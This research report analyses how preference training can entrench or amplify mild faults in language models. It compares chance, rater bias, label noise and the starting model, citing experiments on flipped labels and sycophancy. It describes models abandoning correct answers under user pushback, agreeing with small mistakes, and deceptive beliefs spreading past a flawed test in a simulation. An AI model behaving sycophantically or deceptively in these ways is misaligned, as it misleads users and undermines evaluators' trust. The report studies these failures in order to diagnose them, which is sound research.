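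The rise from 10 to 31.8 percent probably overstates how much deceptive beliefs spread. The 10 percent includes only beliefs drawn from the deceptive cluster, while the 31.8 percent includes every belief with a negative value and a positive test score. The neutral cluster is centered near zero on both measures, so some of its beliefs would have met the second definition from the start.

Eicher then allowed mutation, which replaces some inherited beliefs with random new ones. At the strongest selection setting, average test scores rose from 0.70 to 0.96. With mutation present, however, stronger selection slightly lowered average true value. Some beliefs that scored poorly also spread because they accompanied others that scored well, as in genetic hitchhiking.

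Improving the test's correlation with true value over time reduced the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points, but test scores also fell. Updating the questions to target common deceptive beliefs lowered average true value when Eicher tried it alone. Combining both measures with mutation cut the deceptive share by 8.7 points and raised true value without significantly lowering test scores.

The simulation illustrates how bias and chance can work together. A flawed test removes beliefs that score badly, and chance then partly determines which of the high-scoring beliefs survive. These numbers don't estimate risks for real models, because the simulation treats beliefs as separate units with fixed values, gives every model the same number of them and assumes that all evaluators are alike. It also selects among whole models, whereas preference training changes one model by comparing its responses.

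### Behaviors with no clear tilt

Bias is the better explanation when raters clearly prefer a fault, as in the GPT-4o case or the votes against refusals. It explains much less when raters are nearly indifferent. If raters favored a behavior 50.5 percent of the time, the majority of labels would favor it in 57 percent of datasets with 300 informative pairs, compared with 50 percent if raters had no preference. A dataset would need about 16,000 pairs for the majority to favor the behavior 90 percent of the time. Judgments that share a rater or a set of instructions would provide less evidence than the same number of independent judgments.

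Some measured preferences do come out close to zero. In Community Alignment, another dataset that Movva and colleagues studied, saying that an answer depended on the user's preferences and circumstances changed the win rate by only 1 point, which was not statistically significant. Combining datasets can also produce near ties. Reddit users favored definitive, unqualified answers by 8 points, while raters in the PRISM dataset marked down definitive opinions by 8 points. These features aren't identical, but an equal mix of the two datasets might contain almost no overall preference about how definitive an answer should be.

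A rough calculation shows how many faults each explanation could account for. Suppose a model has 1,000 unwanted habits, and raters' margins are spread evenly from 0.10 in favor of a habit to 0.10 against it. Raters then like 500 habits and dislike 500. The earlier estimate for 300 independent informative pairs per habit implies that the votes would favor about 58 of the disliked habits and, by symmetry, about 442 of the liked ones.

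Bias therefore accounts for most of the 500 faults that training would reward, and those faults are, on average, the more popular ones. Chance adds 58 faults but also removes 58 that raters like, because those lose the vote. Quadrupling the data would halve both numbers and leave the total at 500. More data would reduce the total only if raters disliked most of the habits that the developer wants to avoid.

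## The view that label noise only slows learning

Another rival explanation is that raters make random mistakes, but these don't change what a model eventually learns. The mistakes favor no particular behavior, so they should cancel out and leave a weaker version of the raters' real preference. A developer with noisy labels would need more of them, or more training, but would end up with much the same model. On this view, a bad habit that survives training must have some other cause, or the developer stopped training too soon.

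The algebra behind this view is correct. But it describes averages over unlimited labels, and a preference dataset is finite.

### What random flips do to a margin

Suppose a rater rejects a behavior with probability 1/2 + δ, and an accident then reverses the label with probability ε. The recorded label goes against the behavior if the rater rejected it and no accident happened, or if the rater favored it and an accident reversed the vote. The total probability is

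(1 − ε)(1/2 + δ) + ε(1/2 − δ) = 1/2 + (1 − 2ε)δ

Random flips therefore multiply the margin by 1 − 2ε. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same factor in a proof about reward models. In the caption example, the margin of 0.02 falls to 0.012 with 20 percent flips and to 0.004 with 40 percent. It reaches zero at 50 percent and changes sign only above that rate.

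With unlimited labels, the majority would be right at any flip rate below one half, and the behavior would still become less common. But noise would make it fall less, because the KL penalty weighs the reward against the starting model. With λ = 0.1 and the same assumptions as before, a model that starts out agreeing with 5 percent of small mistakes would end at 2.3 percent with clean labels, 3.2 percent with 20 percent flips and 4.3 percent with 40 percent flips. These are exact solutions, so longer training wouldn't remove the differences.

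### Youden's index and the three regimes

The main theoretical case for the view comes from *Rate or Fate?*, which analyzes a grader that passes or fails each response. The false positive rate is the share of bad responses that the grader passes, and the false negative rate is the share of good responses that it fails. Youden's index, a standard measure of the quality of a diagnostic test, combines them:

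J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

A perfect grader has a J of 1, and a coin toss has a J of 0. If both error rates equal ε, J is 1 − 2ε, the same factor that shrinks a margin.

For a model that gives bad responses with probability p, the mean change in p per update is proportional to

−(J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything here except J is positive, so the sign of J decides what happens. If J is positive, bad responses die out. If J is zero, there is no systematic change and only drift remains. If J is negative, bad responses take over. Halving J from 1 to 0.5 roughly doubles the number of updates needed to reach the same point. The paper's slogan for the positive regime is "rate, not fate".

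To test this, the researchers trained Qwen-2.5-3B, a small open model, to write Python programs. They used GRPO with groups of eight responses, 10,239 training problems and no KL penalty. They checked each program with unit tests, then reversed some of the verdicts at random. They ran each setting five times for 1,410 updates and measured accuracy on 594 other problems. The model started at about 12.8 percent.

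| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.16% |

The direction of change matched the theory each time, but the collapse at −0.1 was faster than such a small negative value would suggest. This may be because failing models wrote longer responses, which the software cut off and counted as failures, lowering J further.

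False positives did more damage than false negatives at the same J, and the formula accounts for this. When 87 percent of responses are wrong, J/σ is about 1.6 with only false negatives but 0.7 with only false positives, because rewards vary more when the grader passes most wrong responses.

The experiment is weaker evidence that noise leaves the final result unchanged. When training stopped, the runs with a positive J were still 2 to 6 points behind the clean ones, and the researchers don't claim to know where those runs would have ended up. According to their own theory, a model trained with a KL penalty settles at a level of bad responses that depends on J.

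The experiment also doesn't cover weak preferences, since its smallest positive J was 0.3. If we treat each vote in the caption example as a verdict on which response is better, a 52 to 48 split has a J of 0.04. With 40 percent flips, J falls to 0.008.

Slower learning also gives chance more room, because noise weakens selection without weakening drift. In the earlier example of replicator updates with N equal to 80, a behavior with a disadvantage of 0.08 took over from a starting share of 50 percent in 0.17 percent of runs. If grading errors cut that disadvantage to a fifth and left the variance of the rewards unchanged, it would take over in 22 percent of runs. (Ordinary gradient updates would still make a complete takeover unlikely.)

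### Experiments with flipped labels

Some models learn well even with a lot of noise. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty graders, describes an experiment that reversed the rewards on 40 percent of math questions. Qwen2.5-7B's score on a standard test still rose from 4.82 to 72.02 percent, compared with 75.85 percent without noise. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30 percent of rewards reversed, even though J is 0.4 at that noise level and the theory predicts only slower learning.

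How errors are distributed also matters. Reversing rewards for whole groups of responses, at rates up to 15 percent, lowered performance by less than 2 points, while reversing 10 percent of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. In another training setup, reversing individual rewards lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points. Part of that loss may have come from the setup itself, which lacked the usual limit on how far one update can move the model.

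*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) suggests one reason for the difference between models. It describes training several models on small sets of problems, typically 2,048, with some of the labels corrupted. With up to 30 percent corruption, most models did nearly as well on new problems as they did with clean labels. However, a Llama model earned almost the same rewards during training no matter how many labels were wrong, which indicates that it was memorizing the fixed set of errors instead of averaging them out.

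Longer training on noisy data can make a model worse. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), models trained on noisy data began to do worse on a hard math test after 400 training steps, while a model trained on clean data kept improving. Five algorithms more advanced than GRPO did no better on the same noisy data.

The closest evidence for preference training comes from two studies that flipped labels in HH-RLHF before running DPO on versions of Llama-3.2-3B. In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a modest drop in performance with 40 percent of labels flipped. Wang and colleagues found a drop three times as large.

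| | Nishimori and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Instruction-tuned version | Base version |
| Passes over the preference data | 1 | 3 |
| Judge | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5 |
| Opponent in the comparison | A reference response | The model before preference training |
| Win rate, no added flips | 84.5% | 85.4% |
| Win rate, 40 percent flips | 79.6% | 69.8% |

The number of passes is a plausible cause. As training proceeds, many of the wrongly ranked pairs that DPO weights most heavily have flipped labels, and each extra pass gives the model another chance to fit them. But the two studies also measured win rates against different opponents. In the second study, a win rate of 50 percent means that preference training achieved nothing, while in the first, a model might beat the reference responses quite often without any preference training. Neither study varied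 one factor at a time, so the cause is uncertain.

Other results from the same two studies also point to overfitting. Nishimori and colleagues trained a small network on 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits, where the larger digit usually won. After 100 passes with the standard loss, the network picked the larger digit in new pairs 89.8 percent of the time with no added flips and 58.3 percent with 40 percent of labels flipped, although the labels still favored the larger digit on average. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen-3-1.7B with a reward model and GRPO, flipping 40 percent of the labels lowered its win rate against its starting point from 55.0 to 48.5 percent, which erased the benefit of preference training.

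These datasets were already noisy. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) cites estimates that more than a quarter of the labels in HH-RLHF are wrong. If exactly a quarter had been flipped at random, randomly flipping 40 percent of the resulting labels would multiply margins by 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1, which is equivalent to a total flip rate of 45 percent.

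A large scaling study gives more support to the view that noise mainly slows learning. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters. They trained much smaller reward models on its judgments, used these smaller models to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses, and scored the picks with the large model. As the number of training comparisons M rose from 600 to 300,000, the best score achieved grew roughly as √(log M).

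They then replaced the large model's verdicts with random votes, drawn once from the Bradley-Terry formula and kept fixed, changing 33.6 percent of the 300,000 labels. The same curve still fitted well, explaining 95 to 96 percent of the variation instead of about 99 percent. Aouad and colleagues suggest that more comparisons are needed for the noise to average out.

So more data keeps helping even when a third of the labels are altered. But the researchers fitted the height and slope of each curve separately, so a good fit doesn't mean noisy labels produced equally good results. The errors were also milder than uniform flips, because the Bradley-Terry formula rarely reverses a clear preference.

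### Weak preferences in a fixed dataset

In the Python experiment, each response got its own random error, so a wrong verdict on one response did not affect the next. In a fixed dataset, labels are flipped only once, so if most of them are wrong, more training cannot correct the error.

The chance of a wrong majority follows from replacing δ with (1 − 2ε)δ in the earlier formula. This original calculation assumes 300 independent informative pairs:

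| Margin (δ) | No flips | 20 percent flips | 40 percent flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 24% | 34% | 44% |
| 0.10 | 0.03% | 1.9% | 24% |
| 0.30 | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | 1.9% |

Even heavy label noise usually leaves the sign of a strong preference unchanged, but it makes the sign of a weak one little better than chance. In population genetics terms, noise widens the range of nearly neutral behaviors. In the earlier example of 500 disfavored behaviors with margins spread evenly between 0 and 0.10, the expected number with the wrong sign rises from 58 to about 94 when 20 percent of labels are flipped, and to about 184 when 40 percent are.

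Im and Li reach a similar conclusion for a model that learns to tell two kinds of example apart. With unlimited data, it could tolerate any flip rate below one half. With N examples, their guarantee holds only up to a flip rate somewhat below one half. The gap shrinks roughly as √(log N / N) and is larger when the examples of each kind are less tightly clustered in the model's internal representation.

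They tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B on statements about two traits, with 0 to 50 percent of the labels flipped. The model represented the two sides of "desire to remove safety precautions" less distinctly than those of "willingness to make acausal trades", and its accuracy on the first trait fell sooner as more labels were flipped. Unlike a margin, this kind of separation concerns how easily the model can distinguish the examples, not how strongly raters feel. A behavior that is hard for the model to recognize may therefore be vulnerable to noise even when raters clearly dislike it.

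### Correcting for the flips

Developers can adjust the training loss to allow for random flips. One earlier method, robust DPO (rDPO), uses an estimate of the flip rate and replaces the usual loss with

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss for the recorded label − ε × loss for the opposite label] / (1 − 2ε)

Averaged over the random label flips, the corrected loss equals the loss on clean labels. With a flip rate ε of 40 percent, each recorded vote counts as three votes for the chosen response and minus two for the other. This multiplies the measured margin by 1/(1 − 2ε), here 5, which on average restores it to its true size.

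The correction stretches the sampling error by the same factor. With 300 informative pairs, the standard error of the vote share rises from 2.9 to 14.4 percentage points. It can't move a vote share across 50 percent, so the chance of a wrong majority stays at 44 percent, but a wrong majority does more damage. If the recorded votes came out 52 to 48 for agreeing with the mistake, the correction would treat them as 60 to 40. With λ = 0.1, a model that started at 5 percent agreement would then rise to 75 percent, instead of 10 percent without the correction.

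Results differ on how much rDPO helps. Nishimori and colleagues gave it the true flip rate, and with 40 percent of labels flipped it scored 79.7 percent on HH-RLHF, against 79.6 for ordinary DPO. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, it scored 84.4 percent against 69.8. But rDPO also beat DPO in those experiments when no flips were added, by 14 points on a dataset of summaries, and the researchers tuned its settings separately for each noise level. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from a better-tuned loss rather than from correcting for the flips.

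Both groups also propose their own losses. Nishimori and colleagues use symmetric losses, in which the losses for a label and its opposite always add up to the same constant. Random flips then rescale the average loss without moving its minimum. With 40 percent of labels flipped, the best of these losses scored 82.1 percent on HH-RLHF. Nishimori and colleagues note that their guarantee requires unlimited data and the same flip rate for every pair.

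The loss that Wang and colleagues propose reduces the influence of labels that the model strongly contradicts, and it scored 85.6 percent. Its theory assumes that one response in each pair is truly preferred with certainty, so any disagreement among raters counts as error. This assumption fits poorly when raters are almost evenly split. At the setting they recommend for general use, which corresponds to a flip rate of 44 percent, the loss would treat a 52 to 48 split as 68 to 32, and any majority above about 56 percent as unanimous. When people really are divided over a habit, this turns a slight majority, right or wrong, into a strong preference.

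### What overall scores can't show

Nearly all the flip experiments measure general performance, such as accuracy or win rate. Clear preferences contribute most to these scores, and a change in a minor habit hardly affects them. Suppose a model went from always correcting small mistakes to always agreeing with them. If 5 percent of prompts contain such a mistake, and the agreeing response wins 48 percent of the time instead of 50, the overall win rate falls by 0.1 percentage points. Wang and colleagues tested on 1,000 prompts, which gives a standard error of more than 1 percentage point.

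The scaling study has the same limitation. Its fitted curve implies that halving the dataset from 300,000 comparisons would lose only about a tenth of the improvement gained between 600 and 300,000, but the earlier estimate for many behaviors implies that halving the data would raise the number of habits with the wrong sign by about 41 percent.

Wang and colleagues also tested flips concentrated on pairs with similar reward scores. If clear preferences alone determined the win rate, these flips should have done less harm than uniform ones. At an average flip rate of 20 percent, DPO's win rate was 68.7 percent with concentrated flips and 68.2 percent with uniform flips. At 40 percent, the win rates were 56.4 and 58.2 percent, respectively. The concentrated flips showed no sign of doing less harm, though at average flip rates this high, many clear pairs probably had flipped labels too.

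### Errors that lean one way

The factor 1 − 2ε applies only if accidents are equally likely in both directions. Suppose some raters in the caption example overlook the wrong year and choose the agreeing response because it reads more smoothly, while nobody makes the opposite mistake. If this happens to 5 percent of the raters who would otherwise have rejected the behavior, the share of votes against it falls from 52 to 49.4 percent, so the majority now favors it. Randomly flipping 40 percent of the votes would have shrunk the original majority but not reversed it.

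In general, let e₁ be the error rate among raters who would have rejected the behavior, and e₂ the rate among those who would have favored it. Then

recorded margin = (1 − e₁ − e₂)δ + (e₂ − e₁)/2

The first term has the same form as J times δ. The second, label bias, doesn't depend on δ, so it determines the outcome more easily when the margin is small. With a margin of 0.02 and no errors in the other direction, an e₁ of about 4 percent erases the preference. The Python graders could make far more one-sided errors without reversing learning, because they still passed good programs more often than bad ones.

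Some errors that look one-sided cancel out. Nishimori and colleagues prove that unequal error rates can be equivalent to random flips, because swapping the two responses also swaps the label. This applies to a rater who tends to pick whichever response comes first, as long as the order is random. But one of their examples is a rater who favors GPT-4's responses over GPT-3's regardless of quality. This rater makes the same error in either order, so swapping the responses doesn't remove it.

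## The view that the starting model decides

A third rival explanation is that a mild fault survives preference training because the starting model already had it and the preference data are barely relevant to it. This explanation requires neither luck nor bias in the labels.

In population genetics, the counterpart is a neutral variant, whose chance of taking over equals its starting share. This follows from Kimura's formula, which *Fluctuation theorems and exact multi-allele fixation probabilities* (Yuzbashyan, Feigel and Morozov, 2026) rederives using methods from statistical physics. A high starting share also protects variants that selection would otherwise remove. When Ns is 5, a harmful variant that starts at 50 percent takes over less than 1 percent of the time, but one that starts at 95 percent takes over 61 percent of the time.

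Preference training usually starts with a model that has just been through supervised fine-tuning, where it learned to imitate examples of good answers.

### Stances before and after preference training

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked how the opinions in a model's answers change during training. They use "drift" for any change, whether or not chance caused it. They fine-tuned four base models (Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen 3 with 4 and 8 billion) separately on WildChat, which contains real conversations between people and chatbots, and on Alpaca, which contains synthetic instructions and answers. At regular checkpoints, they asked each model 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as abortion and immigration, and collected five answers to each question. GPT-4o then classified each answer as supportive of the topic, opposed to it or neutral.

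Fine-tuning changed the models' stances quickly. When the smaller Llama model trained on WildChat, its share of neutral answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points and came close to its peak within the first 9 percent of training. Training on Alpaca raised the neutral share by only 1 point and the supportive share by 15. These changes reflect the training examples related to the test questions, of which 63 percent were neutral in WildChat and 62 percent were supportive in Alpaca.

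Preference training usually changed the models' stances much less than fine-tuning had. Bhatia and colleagues used about 61,000 pairs from each of two standard datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, and trained with PPO, DPO and SimPO, a variant of DPO that drops the comparison with the starting model. With UltraFeedback, no stance on abortion moved by more than 13 points, whereas fine-tuning on WildChat had raised the neutral share by 73. But their summary, "minimal to no value drift", is too strong for some topics. On climate change, SimPO lowered the neutral share by 24 points, about as much as fine-tuning on WildChat had raised it.

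They attribute the small changes to the content of the pairs. In both datasets, the chosen and rejected responses usually express nearly the same stance and often differ only in style or tone, so even a large dataset may contain few pairs informative about a stance.

### Where variety disappears

If preference training rarely changes a model's habits, most variants should disappear before it begins. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, looked for the stage where this happens in Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers release a checkpoint after each training stage. They had 7-billion-parameter versions answer each prompt from 15 tasks 16 times and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

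The Think models had learned from the reasoning of two teacher models, and the Instruct models from a broader mix of sources. The RL-Zero models skipped both fine-tuning and DPO. The table gives the average change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Models | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
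| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

The Think models fit the view well, since they lost almost no variety after fine-tuning. The Instruct models fit it less well, because fine-tuning left them with more variety and DPO then removed much of it. Reinforcement learning removed little variety from the RL-Zero models even though it had no KL penalty, which counts against the idea that repeated sampling quickly eliminates variants. However, these models had also learned less, solving 50 to 61 percent of a set of grade-school math problems, compared with 93 percent for the final Think model.

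Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, roughly 60 percent of the loss remained on math problems and less than 10 percent on one set of coding problems. They also point out that their measures can't identify which viewpoints a model has lost. Fine-tuning might remove a mild fault, or the fault might be the variant that remains.

Which of these happens may depend on chance. In biology, a founder effect occurs when a few individuals start a new population and their unusual traits become common in it. The two teachers of the Think models are founders in this sense. The number of examples also matters. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the roughly 47,000 training examples in Alpaca gives the writer an opportunity to agree with a small mistake, and the writer agrees 5 percent of the time. The share of agreement among those 47 examples then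 has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. If the starting model determines the outcome, chance may have acted one stage earlier, during that model's training.

However, variants lost in fine-tuning can come back. The Instruct models started as copies of the fine-tuned Think model, and further fine-tuning on the broader data restored a median of 40 percent of the variety the Think model had lost.

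### The KL penalty as an anchor

Even when the preference data bear on a behavior, the KL penalty makes the result depend on the starting model. The derivation in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) implies that as a response becomes rarer, the penalty against reducing it further grows steeper without limit, so the exact solution never removes a response completely. The same is true of the rival response, so neither can reach 100 percent. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves this for any starting model that gives every option some probability.

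Suppose a model shows a behavior in 5 percent of its responses and the behavior earns a reward 0.1 lower than the alternative, equivalent to a vote of about 52.5 to 47.5 against it. With λ = 0.1, training divides the odds of the behavior by e, or about 2.7. The odds fall from 1:19 to about 1:52, so the behavior still appears in about 1.9 percent of responses. Cutting it to 0.1 percent would take a reward gap of about 0.4, or a vote of roughly 60 to 40.

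The starting share can matter more than whether raters favor the behavior. If the reward were 0.1 higher instead of lower, the same model would rise from 5 to 12.5 percent. A model that started at 30 percent, with raters against the behavior, would fall only to 13.6 percent and would still show the behavior more often than the model that started at 5 percent with raters in favor.

The anchor is weaker in practice than in theory. With λ = 0.01, the behavior in the first example would fall from 5 percent to about 2 in a million, too rare for anyone to notice. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing average reward creates the pressure toward a single outcome, and that a KL penalty only opposes this pressure and needs careful tuning. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the network may be unable to represent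 the exact solution. The qualitative prediction is that, with a small penalty, training may then push the model toward a few high-scoring answers, so that it loses the variety the penalty should have preserved.

The anchor also doesn't explain why stances moved so little in the experiments with standard datasets. With few informative pairs, the exact solution should vary widely from one dataset to another. If raters are evenly split on a behavior and 300 pairs are informative, the measured reward gap has a standard error of about 0.12. With λ = 0.1, an error of that size multiplies or divides the odds of the behavior by about 3. With 30 informative pairs, the factor is nearly 40. The view that the starting model decides therefore requires more than a scarcity of informative pairs. Either the reward model must score the behavior mainly by its resemblance to other behaviors, or training must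 stop well short of the exact solution.

### A similar formula in evolution

The exact solution closely resembles a result about evolution over very long periods. *The application of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (Sella and Hirsh, 2005) showed that certain models of evolution have the same mathematical form as systems in physics. The main condition, as *Population genetics of translational robustness* (Wilke and Drummond) explains, is that mutations must be so rare that almost the whole population carries the same variant at any given time. Now and then a new mutation appears and either dies out or takes over.

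Suppose two variants mutate into each other equally often and the logarithms of their fitness differ by s. By Kimura's formula, a mutation from the worse variant to the better one takes over exp(2(N − 1)s) times as often as a mutation in the other direction. In the long run, switches in the two directions must balance, so the population spends exp(2(N − 1)s) times as long with the better variant. For any number of variants,

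long-run probability = neutral probability × exp(2(N − 1) × log fitness) / Z

The neutral probability is the share of time the population would spend with a variant if only mutation and drift acted on it. Sella and Hirsh concluded from this balance that harmful and beneficial mutations take over equally often in the long run, which contradicts a basic tenet of the nearly neutral theory.

In preference training, the starting probability replaces the neutral probability, reward replaces log fitness, and 1/λ replaces 2(N − 1). By this match, which is original to this report, training with λ = 0.1 corresponds to evolution in a population of only 6, and training with λ = 0.02 to a population of 26. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that physicists call the shared form the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. This distribution gives the probability of each possible state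 of a system at a given temperature, which corresponds to λ.

Both formulas also work in reverse. In *Biophysical Fitness Landscapes for Transcription Factor Binding Sites*, Haldane, Manhart and Morozov (2014) compared how often DNA sequences occur at binding sites in yeast with how often mutation alone would produce them, and inferred each sequence's fitness from the logarithm of the ratio. DPO infers rewards in the same way, by comparing the trained model with the starting model.

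But the probabilities mean different things. Wilke and Drummond's averages describe one population over a long time. If a harmful variant has a long-run probability of 2 percent, the population is usually free of it, but about 2 percent of the time nearly every individual carries it. A model with a 2 percent fault, by contrast, consistently shows it in 1 response out of 50.

A population's initial makeup also eventually stops affecting its later makeup, because mutation keeps reintroducing lost variants. *Computation and Simulation of Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations* explains that with mutation, neither of two types can take over permanently, and the population settles into a long-run distribution. The KL penalty also prevents permanent loss, but it does so by pulling the model back toward its starting point, so the starting point never stops influencing the model.

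Most importantly for the role of chance, drift weakens selection in a small population, whereas the developer chooses λ. The exact solution contains no randomness, so a mildly disfavored behavior can persist at 2 percent in every training run, even with perfect labels, and look like a nearly neutral variant without any drift.

Biologists have reservations about the formula too. In simulations by Haldane and colleagues, it became inaccurate when mutations were frequent. *Thermodynamics of evolution and the origin of life* also questions whether population size alone should serve as the inverse temperature, and argues for keeping the two separate unless the environment is fixed.

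### Pairs that differ on the behavior

The starting model can explain why a fault persists but usually not why it grows. With two possible behaviors, the exact solution makes one more common only if the reward favors it. So when sycophancy increases during preference training, something besides the starting model must have contributed. Bias or chance may have made the reward favor sycophancy, or self-reinforcement may have made an already common answer more common.

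If, as this view holds, a habit persists because few pairs are informative about it, then training on pairs chosen to differ on that habit should change it. Bhatia and colleagues tested this with stances. They selected 9,453 prompts related to their 11 topics and had a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, write one response to each that supported a given value and one that opposed it. They made one version of the dataset in which the supportive response was always preferred and another with every label reversed.

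The table shows the results for the smaller Llama model after fine-tuning on WildChat. Each figure is the percentage-point change in the share of answers with the preferred stance, averaged over the 11 topics from the published results.

| Method | Labels favor support | Labels favor opposition |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | +42 | +49 |
| SimPO | +17 | +1 |
| PPO | 0 | +5 |

Bhatia and colleagues say that DPO strongly amplifies stances the starting model already favors and only partly shifts the model toward other stances. This fits the result on immigration, where opposition rose by 46 points without becoming the most common stance. But the starting model did not decide the outcome on abortion, where opposition rose by 90 points and so must have started at 10 percent or less and ended at 90 percent or more.

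The PPO and SimPO results seem to support the opposite conclusion, that the starting model decides the outcome even when the pairs differ sharply. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's small effect to its KL penalty, and found that weakening the penalty allowed larger changes. But the penalty probably isn't the whole explanation. They set its weight, λ, to 0.05, so if the reward model had scored supportive answers just 0.5 above neutral ones, the exact solution would have multiplied the odds of support by about 22,000. SimPO has no such penalty and still barely moved the model toward opposition. Both methods used a learning rate one-twentieth of DPO's, so their training may have stopped too early.

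The pairs may also have left something out. They set support against opposition, which gives a reward model little reason to rank either above a neutral answer, and the WildChat model was often neutral. Models fine-tuned on Alpaca took sides more often, and PPO had a large effect on them. When the labels favored opposition, their opposition to progressive economic and social policies rose by 54 points. (The paper prints identical changes for the Llama and Qwen models here, so at least one set is probably a copying error.)

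The experiment also supplied thousands of informative pairs and, at the same time, made their labels unanimous, a margin of 0.5 instead of the 0.02 in the caption example. It therefore shows that preference training can overturn a habit from fine-tuning when the labels are plentiful and consistent, but it does not show how much a narrow majority would change such a habit.

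## How to tell chance from bias

Chance in the labels, biased labels, noise that slowed learning, and the starting model could each make a trained model agree with small mistakes more often than its developer wants. To tell these explanations apart, the developer has to change one thing and train again.

### What each explanation predicts

The table gives the expected effect on the behavior's rate after training. The predictions are original and follow from the earlier calculations. The first column assumes that raters mildly disfavor the behavior.

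| Change | Chance in the labels | Biased labels | Noise that only slows learning | Starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New labels from similar raters | Rises with some sets of labels, falls with most | Rises again | Falls again | Stays near its starting rate |
| More data of the same kind | Falls more reliably | Rises more reliably | Falls a little further, then levels off | Moves slowly, if at all |
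| Fewer random errors | Falls more reliably | Rises further | Falls further | Changes little |
| Stronger optimization | Moves further in whichever direction the votes went | Rises further | Falls further | Moves away from its starting rate |
| Different starting model, same labels | Moves in the same direction as before | Rises again | Falls again | Follows the new model's rate |

The best way to tell chance from bias is to collect new labels. If raters disfavor the behavior by a margin of 0.02, about one in four new datasets with 300 informative pairs would still reward it. If raters favor the behavior by 0.02, about three in four would. Either result can occur in both cases, so a developer needs enough new datasets to tell these proportions apart.

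Adding more data also works, even if the developer keeps the original dataset with the wrong majority. Suppose 300 votes favored the behavior 52 to 48 percent by chance, and the developer adds 2,700 new votes. The combined majority has about a 3 percent chance of still being wrong. Under the view that noise only slows learning, the benefit of more data levels off, because extra labels with the same error rate don't restore the margin that errors removed.

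When raters favor the behavior, cleaner labels make the result worse, because random flips also shrink that preference in the data. If raters favor agreement by 0.02 and λ is 0.1, a model that starts at 5 percent agreement ends at about 8 percent with 20 percent flips and about 10 percent with no flips.

Stronger optimization doesn't separate chance from bias in a single dataset, because it magnifies whatever the reward favors, whether that came from chance or bias, as in the best-of-N tests in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Changing the starting model doesn't help either, because both kinds of majority are in the labels, which stay the same when the model changes.

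### Tests with more data and other starting models

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, came close to the test with more data. They measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user disputes it. An Olmo 3 model did so 12.5 percent of the time before DPO. They then trained it on random subsets of a preference dataset:

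| Pairs | Rate of giving way |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 14.3% |
| 20,000 | 17.9% |
| 50,000 | 27.3% |
| 75,000 | 31.1% |
| 100,000 | 33.0% |

Each size had only one run, so the results don't show how much the rate varies between subsets. But a steady rise like this is expected from a systematic tilt, and reversing all the labels lowered the rate to 0.6 percent. A second starting model, Tülu 3, also became more sycophantic when trained on pairs made in the same way, with its rate rising from 11.4 to 27.0 percent. Training on its developers' own preference data had lowered its rate to 7.0 percent, so the starting model did not determine the outcome here.

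Nobody voted on these pairs, so the tilt did not come from raters' taste. Every response by a large model was labeled better than the response by a much smaller one, and the large model gives in to users about 22 times as often. Blank and colleagues also had an AI judge look for overt agreement in the full dataset that Olmo 3's developers used. When only one response endorsed a user's false premise, that response was labeled as preferred 10.6 percent of the time. A developer who counted the labels on those pairs would have expected less sycophancy. Any test of these explanations therefore has to measure the trained model's behavior as well as count the labels.

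*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The researchers tested three model families, including Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, for abandoning correct answers, echoing users' opinions and sparing users' feelings. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92 percent of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

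Part of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of test. In Blank and colleagues' experiments, when users only said that the answer was wrong, or questioned it, Olmo 3 gave way 12.5 percent of the time before DPO and 31.6 percent afterward. When users named a specific wrong answer, the rates were 97.5 percent before and 96.7 percent afterward. If the starting model already gives way almost every time, preference training has little room to raise the rate, so the test makes the starting model look responsible.

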